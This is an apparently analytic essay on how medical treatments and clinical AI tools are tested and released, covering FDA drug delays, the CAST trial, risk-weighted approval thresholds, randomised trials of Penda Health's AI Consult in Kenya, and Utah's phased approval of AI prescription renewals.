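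The comparison is lopsided because the estimate of harm covers all the time that applications spent at the FDA, while the estimate of benefit covers only the casualties avoided relative to other rich countries, which had regulators and delays of their own. The estimates of lives saved by drugs were, in Gieringer's words, "best guess" figures, drawn partly from conversations with medical experts. But the estimate of harm leaves out patients whom an earlier drug would have saved from disability, and drugs that companies never developed because approval was too expensive. Some of these errors cancel out, though nobody can say how many. A Cato Institute (2024) article nonetheless treats the matter as settled and calls the 1962 law a bigger tragedy than thalidomide.

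### The heart-rhythm drugs

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent these deaths. According to CHI Health's *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, thousands of patients took encainide, flecainide and similar drugs before anyone had properly tested that reasoning. When the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute proposed a trial with a placebo group, some prominent cardiologists were aghast at withholding treatment.

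The trial was the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) describes the design. Researchers randomly assigned a patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed the patient's extra heartbeats. So by the measure doctors had been using, the treatment worked in everyone who was randomized.

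Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers had stopped both drugs in 1989. Companies had earlier records on more than 3,000 patients, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* notes that these gave no indication of the danger. As with the herpes drug IUDR, the harm became clear only when patients on the drugs were compared with a placebo group.

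The number of people these drugs killed in ordinary practice is disputed. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* put it at more than 50,000 in two years. At the rate in CAST, that many deaths would require about a million patients like those in the trial. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, by Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, compared drug sales with national deaths from coronary disease, which kept falling. It ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

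But Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of heart-rhythm drugs had not grown, so the new drugs had mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, the switch would not show up in the national figures. They have a good case against a sudden wave of deaths in the 1980s, but their data can't show how many people this kind of drug had been killing all along.

CAST is a warning about surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the result patients care about. But refusing to use them can also cause harm. Econlib quotes an estimate that American cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because drugs for most cancers take so long to test. Companies can bring drugs for blood cancers to market sooner because researchers have accepted early measures of success for these cancers. For a diagnostic AI, the obvious surrogate is accuracy,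 which is quick to measure, but nobody has yet shown how reliably it predicts survival.

### Visible and invisible victims

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the FDA has a built-in reason to be too slow, because newspapers find and name the victims when it approves a bad drug, while the people who die because it holds back a good one go unnoticed. He calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard" in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* suggests asking, for every FDA press release about a lifesaving drug, how many people died the day before while waiting for it.

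Regulators' caution also has a more sympathetic explanation. Wardell (1978), in *Controls of Drug Utilization*, points out that a newly approved drug can go from a few hundred or thousand closely watched patients to several million in a year, and the regulator can't know how doctors will use it. Wardell thought better monitoring after approval would let the agency be less cautious.

The history partly supports Tabarrok. After Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, the FDA set up a faster route for important drugs, including the arthritis drug Oraflex. Its maker withdrew it in 1982 after it poisoned 61 British and 11 American patients. Critics demanded stricter rules, although some patients said nothing else had helped them as much.

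Deaths from delay sometimes attract public attention. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headed "100,000 Killed" in the month the FDA approved timolol, and AIDS activists later forced the public to notice the harm done by waiting. Deaths from haste can also go unnoticed. Thalidomide's effects were plain to see, but the deaths encainide caused looked like ordinary deaths from heart disease. A regulator that responds to public anger will therefore be strict about recognisable injuries and may be too relaxed about deaths that resemble the disease. Most deaths from an AI's missed diagnoses would be of this second kind.

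Defenders of caution can also reply that a regulator protects more than the current patients. Gieringer accepts that a delay may make consumers more confident that a new drug is safe, so that it reaches a wider market faster once the FDA approves it. He proposed ending compulsory approval and selling untested drugs with the label "NOT FDA APPROVED". The label would warn patients but wouldn't create a comparison group, and few American women with breast cancer had joined a trial when they could get the treatment outside it.

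The approval standard also affects which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose a company privately knows that its drug is useless, and useless drugs pass 0.5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 billion and a trial costs $50 million, running the trial is profitable on average, because a 0.5% chance of $100 billion is worth $500 million. If approval is worth only $1 billion, the chance is worth $5 million and the company would lose money on average. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the FDA's standards are too lax for extremely profitable drugs and too strict for many others. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes trials costing $200 million and also suggests loosening the standard for less profitable drugs.

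Trials of software could be much cheaper than that. At $1 million a trial, even the company with the $1 billion product would profit from testing a useless product, and could try again with the next version. Cheap trials are good for patients, but by this argument they need a stricter pass mark.

### How strict should approval be for each disease?

Drug trials conventionally allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether one figure makes sense for every disease. Their method goes roughly like this:

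1. Assume that half of all candidate drugs work and the rest do nothing except cause side effects.
2. Score the harm of taking a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, based on national data about the side effects of medical care.
3. Score the harm of missing a useful drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale where death counts as 1.
4. Multiply each harm by the number of patients and by the chance of that mistake.
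5. Add the harm done by the trial itself, which exposes some people to a useless drug or delays a useful one for everybody.
6. Find the trial size and pass mark that make the total as small as possible.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
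| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates that the optimal false-positive threshold for approving a drug is 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By those estimates, the standard 2.5% threshold is too conservative for pancreatic cancer and too aggressive for prostate cancer.

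In the pancreatic cancer trial above, the lenient pass mark would let through more than a quarter of useless drugs but reject only about 1% of useful ones. The usual 2.5% standard, applied to a trial of the same size, would reject about 19% of useful drugs. Because missing a useful drug is scored as ten times worse than taking a useless one, the strict standard does almost five times as much harm after the trial as the lenient one.

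The result depends heavily on the first step, though. If only one candidate in ten worked, the same formula would put the best figure for pancreatic cancer at about 4%, close to the conventional standard. The method also treats all useless drugs as equally harmful and ignores how a lenient standard would affect what companies submit. Its merit is that critics have to identify which number they think is wrong.

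Regulators already make some of these adjustments informally. The FDA can accept a greater risk of failure for patients with no other options, and UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by three UCLA researchers for doing this systematically. But the old standard is hard to replace. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blogger's notes on the agency's advice about newer statistical methods, expresses some disappointment that the first approach the agency proposes is to calibrate these methods to the conventional error rate.

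### A model of early release

We can count deaths the same way for a medical AI. Suppose 100,000 patients a year would use it for ten years. There is a 60% chance that it works and prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 200 a year, and a 40% chance that it causes 1 death per 1,000, or 100 a year. A trial would take two years, and we assume for simplicity that its result is always correct.

- **Wait for the trial:** patients get the AI for the last eight years, and only if it works. That saves 0.6 × 200 × 8 = 960 lives on average.
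- **Release at once and never learn:** each year saves (0.6 × 200) − (0.4 × 100) = 80 lives on average, or 800 over ten years.
- **Release at once and still learn in two years:** the first two years save 160 lives on average and the other eight save 960, a total of 1,120.

The ranking changes with the chance that the AI works:

| Chance that it works | Wait two years | Release, never learn | Release, learn in two years |
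|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | −400 | 240 |
| 33% | 533 | 0 | 533 |
| 60% | 960 | 800 | 1,120 |
| 90% | 1,440 | 1,700 | 1,780 |

Using the untested AI breaks even if it has a one-in-three chance of helping, because a one-in-three chance of preventing 2 deaths balances a two-in-three chance of causing 1. Above that, releasing the AI and learning from the results is better than waiting. Releasing it without learning is better than waiting only if the chance is above about 71%, so someone who is only fairly optimistic about an AI should prefer waiting to releasing it without learning.

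Learning after release requires a control group that goes without the AI, which means an average of 0.8 more deaths per 1,000 members. Suppose half of all patients, chosen at random, go without it for two years. That is 100,000 people and 80 more deaths, so the total number of lives saved falls from 1,120 to 1,040. If about 2% of patients would die anyway, a trial of this size would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. A much smaller trial would probably miss it.

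The 960 for waiting also needs correcting because it leaves out patients who get the AI inside the trial. If the developer waits but runs a trial that gives the AI to half of all patients, the trial is the same as the randomised release, so the same number of people use the AI and the total is again 1,040.

In the model, fear of visible harm can also change the decision. Waiting leads to 400 deaths if the AI works, or 240 on average. Releasing it leads to 200 deaths if it doesn't work, or 80 on average. A regulator that gives deaths from release more than three times the weight of deaths from waiting will therefore wait.

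That weighting may be reasonable. If a public failure would make doctors avoid a later, useful AI of the same kind for two years, another 400 people would die. With a 40% chance of failure, that is an average of 160 additional deaths, enough to cancel the whole advantage of early release.

### Withdrawal, updates and shared errors

Early release also looks worse if a harmful AI stays in use after the trial has exposed it. Each extra year adds 40 deaths on average, so the 160-life advantage is gone after four years. Medicine has had similar delays. Gieringer recounts that in 1964 doctors linked a concentrated asthma inhaler to deaths, that the first public warnings came three years later, and that some 3,500 children died. A developer can switch off software on its own servers in a day, but hospitals that run their own copies may take much longer.

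Frequent updates make trial results harder to use. Suppose a version that has passed its trial prevents 2 deaths per 1,000. If its replacement has an independent 60% chance of working, it prevents only 0.8 on average, so switching leads to an average of 120 more deaths a year. Even if an update would prevent 3 deaths per 1,000 if it worked and cause 1 if it didn't, switching without a trial is worthwhile only if the update's chance of working is above 75%. Many updates will meet that threshold because they change little, but the developer needs some evidence of that.

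When all patients use one AI, they share its errors, which makes the outcome more variable but leaves the averages above unchanged. If the AI is released and nothing is learned from its use, there is a 60% chance that it saves 2,000 lives and a 40% chance that it kills 1,000 people. If ten unrelated AIs each served a tenth of the patients, the average would still be 800 lives saved, but the chance of doing harm overall would be only about 5%. However, each AI would need its own trial, and a trial with a tenth of the patients would have less than a 20% chance of detecting the benefit.

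### Bostrom's extension to superintelligence

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this sort of counting to AI that far surpasses human abilities. The philosopher compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would bring medicine that extended this to 1,400. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as:

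(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

In fuller versions of Bostrom's model, the risk falls as safety research advances, and the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it. Researchers would test the finished system during the pause, and the launch would depend on the results. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk would be acceptable, and he also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

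The calculation counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations and misjudges what living people want, since hardly anyone would accept such odds for a chance of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which Haggstrom would require from a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defended the narrow focus as one component of a fuller moral view.

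The hospital model also differs from Bostrom's in assuming that someone can withdraw an AI that turns out to be harmful. Releasing early and learning later is attractive only if that is true. A superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving no one to withdraw it, so all the useful testing has to come before the launch.

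## A randomised rollout of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

From January to April 2025, Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians early access to a medical AI assistant called AI Consult. The other half worked without it as a comparison group.

Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Clinical officers, who have three years' training and a one-year internship, diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that the team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

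### What AI Consult did during a visit

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and many didn't. The version that Penda released in 2025 ran by itself. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe roughly these steps:

1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to the next part.
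2. The software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician decides what to do, and the model checks any changes to the notes.

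Njeri describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Why Penda randomised clinicians

The Kenyan rollout randomly assigned the AI assistant to clinicians, whereas a drug lottery randomly selects patients. Patients got the tool if they happened to see a clinician who had it. Randomising patients would have meant switching the tool on and off throughout each clinician's day, and a clinician reminded to check for anaemia while it was on would probably still remember an hour later when it was off.

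Penda randomised clinicians within each clinic because its clinics serve different kinds of patients. If it had randomised whole clinics, a few with unusually sick patients could have skewed the result.

The study covered 15 of the 16 clinics, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the comparison group. The groups are uneven partly because some clinicians left before the rollout began. The AI group handled 20,589 visits and the comparison group 18,990, for a total of 39,579, slightly fewer than the paper's headline figure of 39,849. These visits provide less evidence than the same number of independent visits would, because one clinician's habits, such as overprescribing antibiotics, may affect hundreds of them. Korom and colleagues allowed for this in a second analysis, which gave similar results for diagnosis and treatment.

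### What the hidden alerts revealed

Penda also ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians who didn't have access, recording its alerts but hiding them from the clinicians. Penda could then compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert.

In the first month, which Penda treated as an induction period, the rate was about 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't. Without shadow mode, Penda would have known that users left many alerts unresolved, but not that the tool was having little effect.

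Penda's staff sat in on visits at every clinic to find out why. So many clinicians were using the software at once that it had slowed down badly, and advice often came too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Following some alerts required tests that the clinics didn't offer or details that their clinicians didn't routinely collect, so Penda rewrote the model's instructions. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to do it earlier.

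From March, Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. It appointed a champion in each clinic and showed each user how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The share of visits in which the first alert was red also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

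Only the AI group got this campaign's coaching and personal scores, so the main result reflects the combined effect of the tool and the campaign. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group during the induction period, which could easily be chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Faster software and better alerts probably explain part of the improvement, but clinicians may also have made fewer errors because they knew a manager was watching.

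### Fewer errors in the notes

To count errors, Korom and colleagues gave the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians didn't know that the study involved AI. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 in four areas, and a score of 1 or 2 meant an error that mattered clinically. The published reductions and estimates of errors averted imply the following error rates for the main period:

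| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) |

On these figures, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. But the raters still found a treatment error in half the visits where clinicians had the tool. They may have been strict, or the notes may have been too thin to show good care. When two raters scored the same treatment, their scores were within one point only two-thirds of the time. Random disagreement of this kind would normally make a real difference between the groups harder to detect rather than create a false one.

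OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked at Penda. The two lead authors hold stock options in Penda, according to a disclosure in a later paper. Nearly everyone involved therefore had a reason to hope for a good result, although the random assignment and blinded ratings limited what anyone could do to favor the tool.

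A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. If two clinicians both ask about allergies but only the one with the tool writes down the answer, the raters will see an error in the other clinician's visit, although both patients got the same care. This could explain much of the large fall in history-taking errors. It is less likely to explain all of the fall in treatment errors, since writing longer notes doesn't correct a wrong prescription.

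Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may also have learned from the tool to write notes that a language model would rate highly. When the team had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem. At two clinics in Nigeria, physicians saw the same patients as the health workers, then judged care plans written with and without AI help, not knowing which was which. This costs more than reading notes, but a physician who has examined the patient can tell bad care from bad record-keeping.

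Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. One clinician reported a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Sharing would make the groups more alike, so the study would underestimate the tool's effect. Sharing was probably limited, because the proportion of visits that started with a red alert barely changed among clinicians without the tool.

### Did patients get better?

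Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of patients gave an answer. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere than patients who had received only appropriate ones. The typical visit lasted 16 minutes in the AI group and 13 in the other.

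Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, seven about the AI group and five about the group without it. Penda's reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of these cases. In six of them, three in each group, they thought following the tool's alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm.

Safety reports are a weak check, because staff report only what they notice. Penda had also audited 100 responses from the 2024 version and found none unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits that used the same version and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). If that is the true rate, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 is about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews must have applied different standards.

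The panel may have been too harsh. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases the panel classed as major, and many of those involved failing to correct a clinician's mistake. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had hurt. But keeping a human in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), and when their own notes contained a risk and the tool offered useful advice, they mostly carried on as before.

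### The second trial

Four days after the first study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a trial of nearly the same tool at all 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

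The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
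| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 | 17 |

Treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics: 73% of patients at the Zimmerman clinic saw a clinician with the tool, compared with only 13% at Pipeline. If one clinic has more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, whichever group has more patients there will look worse. Comparing patients within clinics corrects for this, so the adjusted figure is probably the better one, but it is consistent with anything from a 45% fall in the odds to an 8% rise. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and said it wasn't statistically significant, but didn't mention that the raw count was higher with the tool.

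The physicians also rated 2,000 visits from the clinicians' notes, and again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure in adults who had it. Although some of these comparisons included few patients, they strengthen the suspicion that the tool improved notes more than care.

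A more hopeful reading is that the tool prevented errors that would rarely have led to treatment failures, since most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does. The first study implies about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. The second trial's best estimate is 0.5 fewer treatment failures per 100 patients, or 1.3 at the optimistic end. If the tool prevented errors at the same rate in both studies, about one in 14 of those errors would have led to a failure within two weeks, or one in five or six at the optimistic end. Two weeks is also too short to see the harm from untreated high blood pressure.

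Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was very ambitious for a tool that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial at the health nonprofit PATH, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Penda sees that many patients in a few months, but researchers would have to follow up with all of them.

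Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red-alert advice that the physicians reviewed. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool in the first rollout and may have kept habits they learned from it. Penda's care was also already fairly good, since simpler computer reminders had raised its compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% by 2020.

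The assistant cost about 4 cents per patient to run, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. I still think the trial's result is disappointing for anyone who took the first study's 16% and 13% as a measure of better health.

### The ladder of deployment

Developers usually describe the introduction of medical AI as a five-step process. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 8,532 AI studies on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov by the step each had reached.

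| Step | What happens | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The AI runs on old records | 3,259 |
| Shadow mode | It runs on current patients, with its output hidden | 1,802 |
| Supervised use | Clinicians see its advice as part of a study | 3,368 |
| Routine use | It is part of ordinary care | About 97 |
| Partial autonomy | It acts without approval for each decision | 6 or 184 |

The figure for routine use is what remains after subtracting the other steps, with partial autonomy counted as 6. Rokach got the 6 from the studies' stage labels, but considers 184, from a separate classification by autonomy, more reliable. About two-thirds of the 184 concern automatic insulin delivery for diabetes.

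So in almost 60% of the studies, the AI could not have affected anyone's care. The table doesn't show how many products reach each step, because one product may have several studies and hospitals often introduce AI without registering a study. The second Penda trial is in a Pan-African registry, so this survey may have missed it. For the same reason, Africa's share of AI trials may be a little higher than the 2.2% that Rokach reports.

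Penda didn't go through the stages in order. Clinicians were using the first version with patients in 2024, and in 2025 shadow mode ran alongside live use to provide a comparison. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a silent phase before anyone sees the advice, with criteria for moving on that the developer sets beforehand. At Penda, a week of shadow mode for every clinician might have exposed the slow responses, since too many simultaneous requests caused them, but it couldn't have shown that clinicians would ignore the alerts. Xu and colleagues say that success in silent use doesn't by itself justify going live.

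### Was it right to withhold the tool?

Software that costs 4 cents a patient isn't scarce the way a donor liver is, and Penda was already generating alerts for the comparison group but hiding them from clinicians. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician in that group. AI Consult had produced several red alerts, which nobody saw, calling for closer checks of the heart and lungs.

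That case is hard to defend to the patient's family. But about 40% of visits in that group ended with a red alert unresolved, so a hidden alert before a death is weaker evidence than it seems. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts about low oxygen. This was early in the induction period, when the pop-ups didn't reliably appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

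When the rollout began, nobody knew whether the tool helped, and a quick release to everyone would have exposed twice as many patients to slow software and unsuitable alerts. The second trial suggests that withholding it did little harm. Its best estimate is that the 4,654 patients in the comparison group had about 23 more treatment failures than they would have had with the tool, and most failures were less serious than a hospital stay. I think the random split was justified, but that Penda should have turned on a short list of alerts for the most dangerous problems, such as low oxygen in an infant, for every patient. This would have slightly weakened the comparison.

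Consent was weaker in the first study. An ethics committee in Kenya decided that Penda's general consent form was enough, because patients were getting the care they would have had in any phased rollout. Patients who didn't sign the form were left out of the analysis, but their clinician might still have used AI. In the second trial, researchers told patients about the AI and asked for written consent. Only 3% of eligible patients declined, so asking was evidently feasible.

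### Testing first in a poorer country

An American company's model was tried on Kenyan patients under lighter rules than it might have faced in the United States. Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit, so most external oversight came from ethics committees, health officials and, in the second trial, an independent safety board. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital, warned in Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm and that "oversight has to stay active".

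On the other hand, these patients may have more to gain. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. A trial in Boston also wouldn't have shown whether the tool works in Nairobi. The 2024 version read "FGC", clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. If companies tested only in rich countries, Kenyan clinics would have to wait for the tool or use it without local evidence.

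It matters who wanted the test and who benefits afterwards. Penda had been building decision aids for years before OpenAI funded a study, and Kenyan researchers helped design and lead the second trial. Njeri was still using the tool in 2026. But Penda's clinics are urban and private, with their own laboratories and pharmacies. A rural public clinic might gain more because its care has more room to improve, or less because it can't carry out the tests the tool recommends. Mateen wants to introduce the tool around the world, but neither trial included the patients furthest from a doctor.

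## Utah's phased approval of AI prescription renewals

AI Consult could only advise Penda's clinicians, but in a Utah pilot an AI may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor seeing them first. The start-up Doctronic runs the pilot under a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a state suspends certain rules so that a company can test a product in use. Utah and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, which became public in January 2026.

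The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew 192 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) lists painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs as excluded, but the 192 medicines include ibuprofen and naproxen, so the exclusion must cover only stronger painkillers.

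A renewal goes roughly like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. The AI approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
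5. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The patient or pharmacist can still ask for a doctor.

Each renewal costs the patient $4, which Doctronic says covers identity checks and retrieving records (Medical Economics, 2026). But the agreement required Doctronic to pay for identity checks itself, so the fee looks like a breach unless the state agreed to a change.

Utah limits the AI's autonomy, and expands it in three phases, rather than rationing places. Any resident with an eligible prescription can apply.

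### From 250 patients to spot checks

| Phase | Who it covers | When a doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, in every case |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press reports describe a stricter rule than the signed agreement does. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics reported much the same. The agreement counts the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't set a separate count for each drug category. Its list has nine categories, so 250 checks in each would make 2,250. Doctronic may have promised reporters more than it had signed, or the state may have amended the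 plan, which it can do in writing.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that the AI must show "consistent safety", as well as reach 250 patients, before moving to the next phase. But the agreement only lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, and sets no thresholds for passing.

### Why agreement is both 91% and 97%

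The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as a need for new blood tests. Doctronic's own physicians then reviewed its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the two figures for agreement:

- In 91% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor agreed.
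- In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, and the case went to a second doctor. Counting every renewal that either doctor accepted gives 97%.

The second review could only raise the score, because it covered only the renewals the first doctor doubted. Suppose the second doctors were as strict as the first and would also have accepted 91% of all these renewals. Six of those 91 percentage points come from renewals the first doctor doubted, so both doctors would have accepted only 85%. The 91% is the fairest of the three figures because it shows the share of renewals one ordinary reviewer would have accepted.

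Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the main later figures, which come from reports that Doctronic sent to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the reports, and KUER, a public radio station, published them in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Doctronic has reported no adverse events.

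Fewer than 600 renewals out of 2,317 requests is about a quarter, which seems inconsistent with an approval rate of 72%. The 72% probably excludes requests that never reached a decision, perhaps because the patient gave up or wanted an unlisted drug. If the 13 flagged renewals were among the 600, the AI made a questionable decision in a little over 2% of them. That fits the earlier result, in which neither doctor accepted 3%.

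The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check Doctronic's figures. That is better than relying on the company's doctors, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the volunteers are not official auditors.

### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the AI makes a serious error with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

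(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

So phase one can expose a very bad system. An AI that made a serious error in one case in 20 would almost certainly fail, but one that made a serious error in one case in 100 would still have about an 8% chance of passing with no errors. Doctronic's founders hoped to serve tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and at that scale a 1% error rate would mean hundreds of serious errors.

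The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the figure for phase one doubles to 2.4%. It also assumes that later patients will resemble the first ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users". If the first users are mostly healthy people with one simple prescription, their results will be weak evidence of the risk to an 80-year-old who takes nine drugs.

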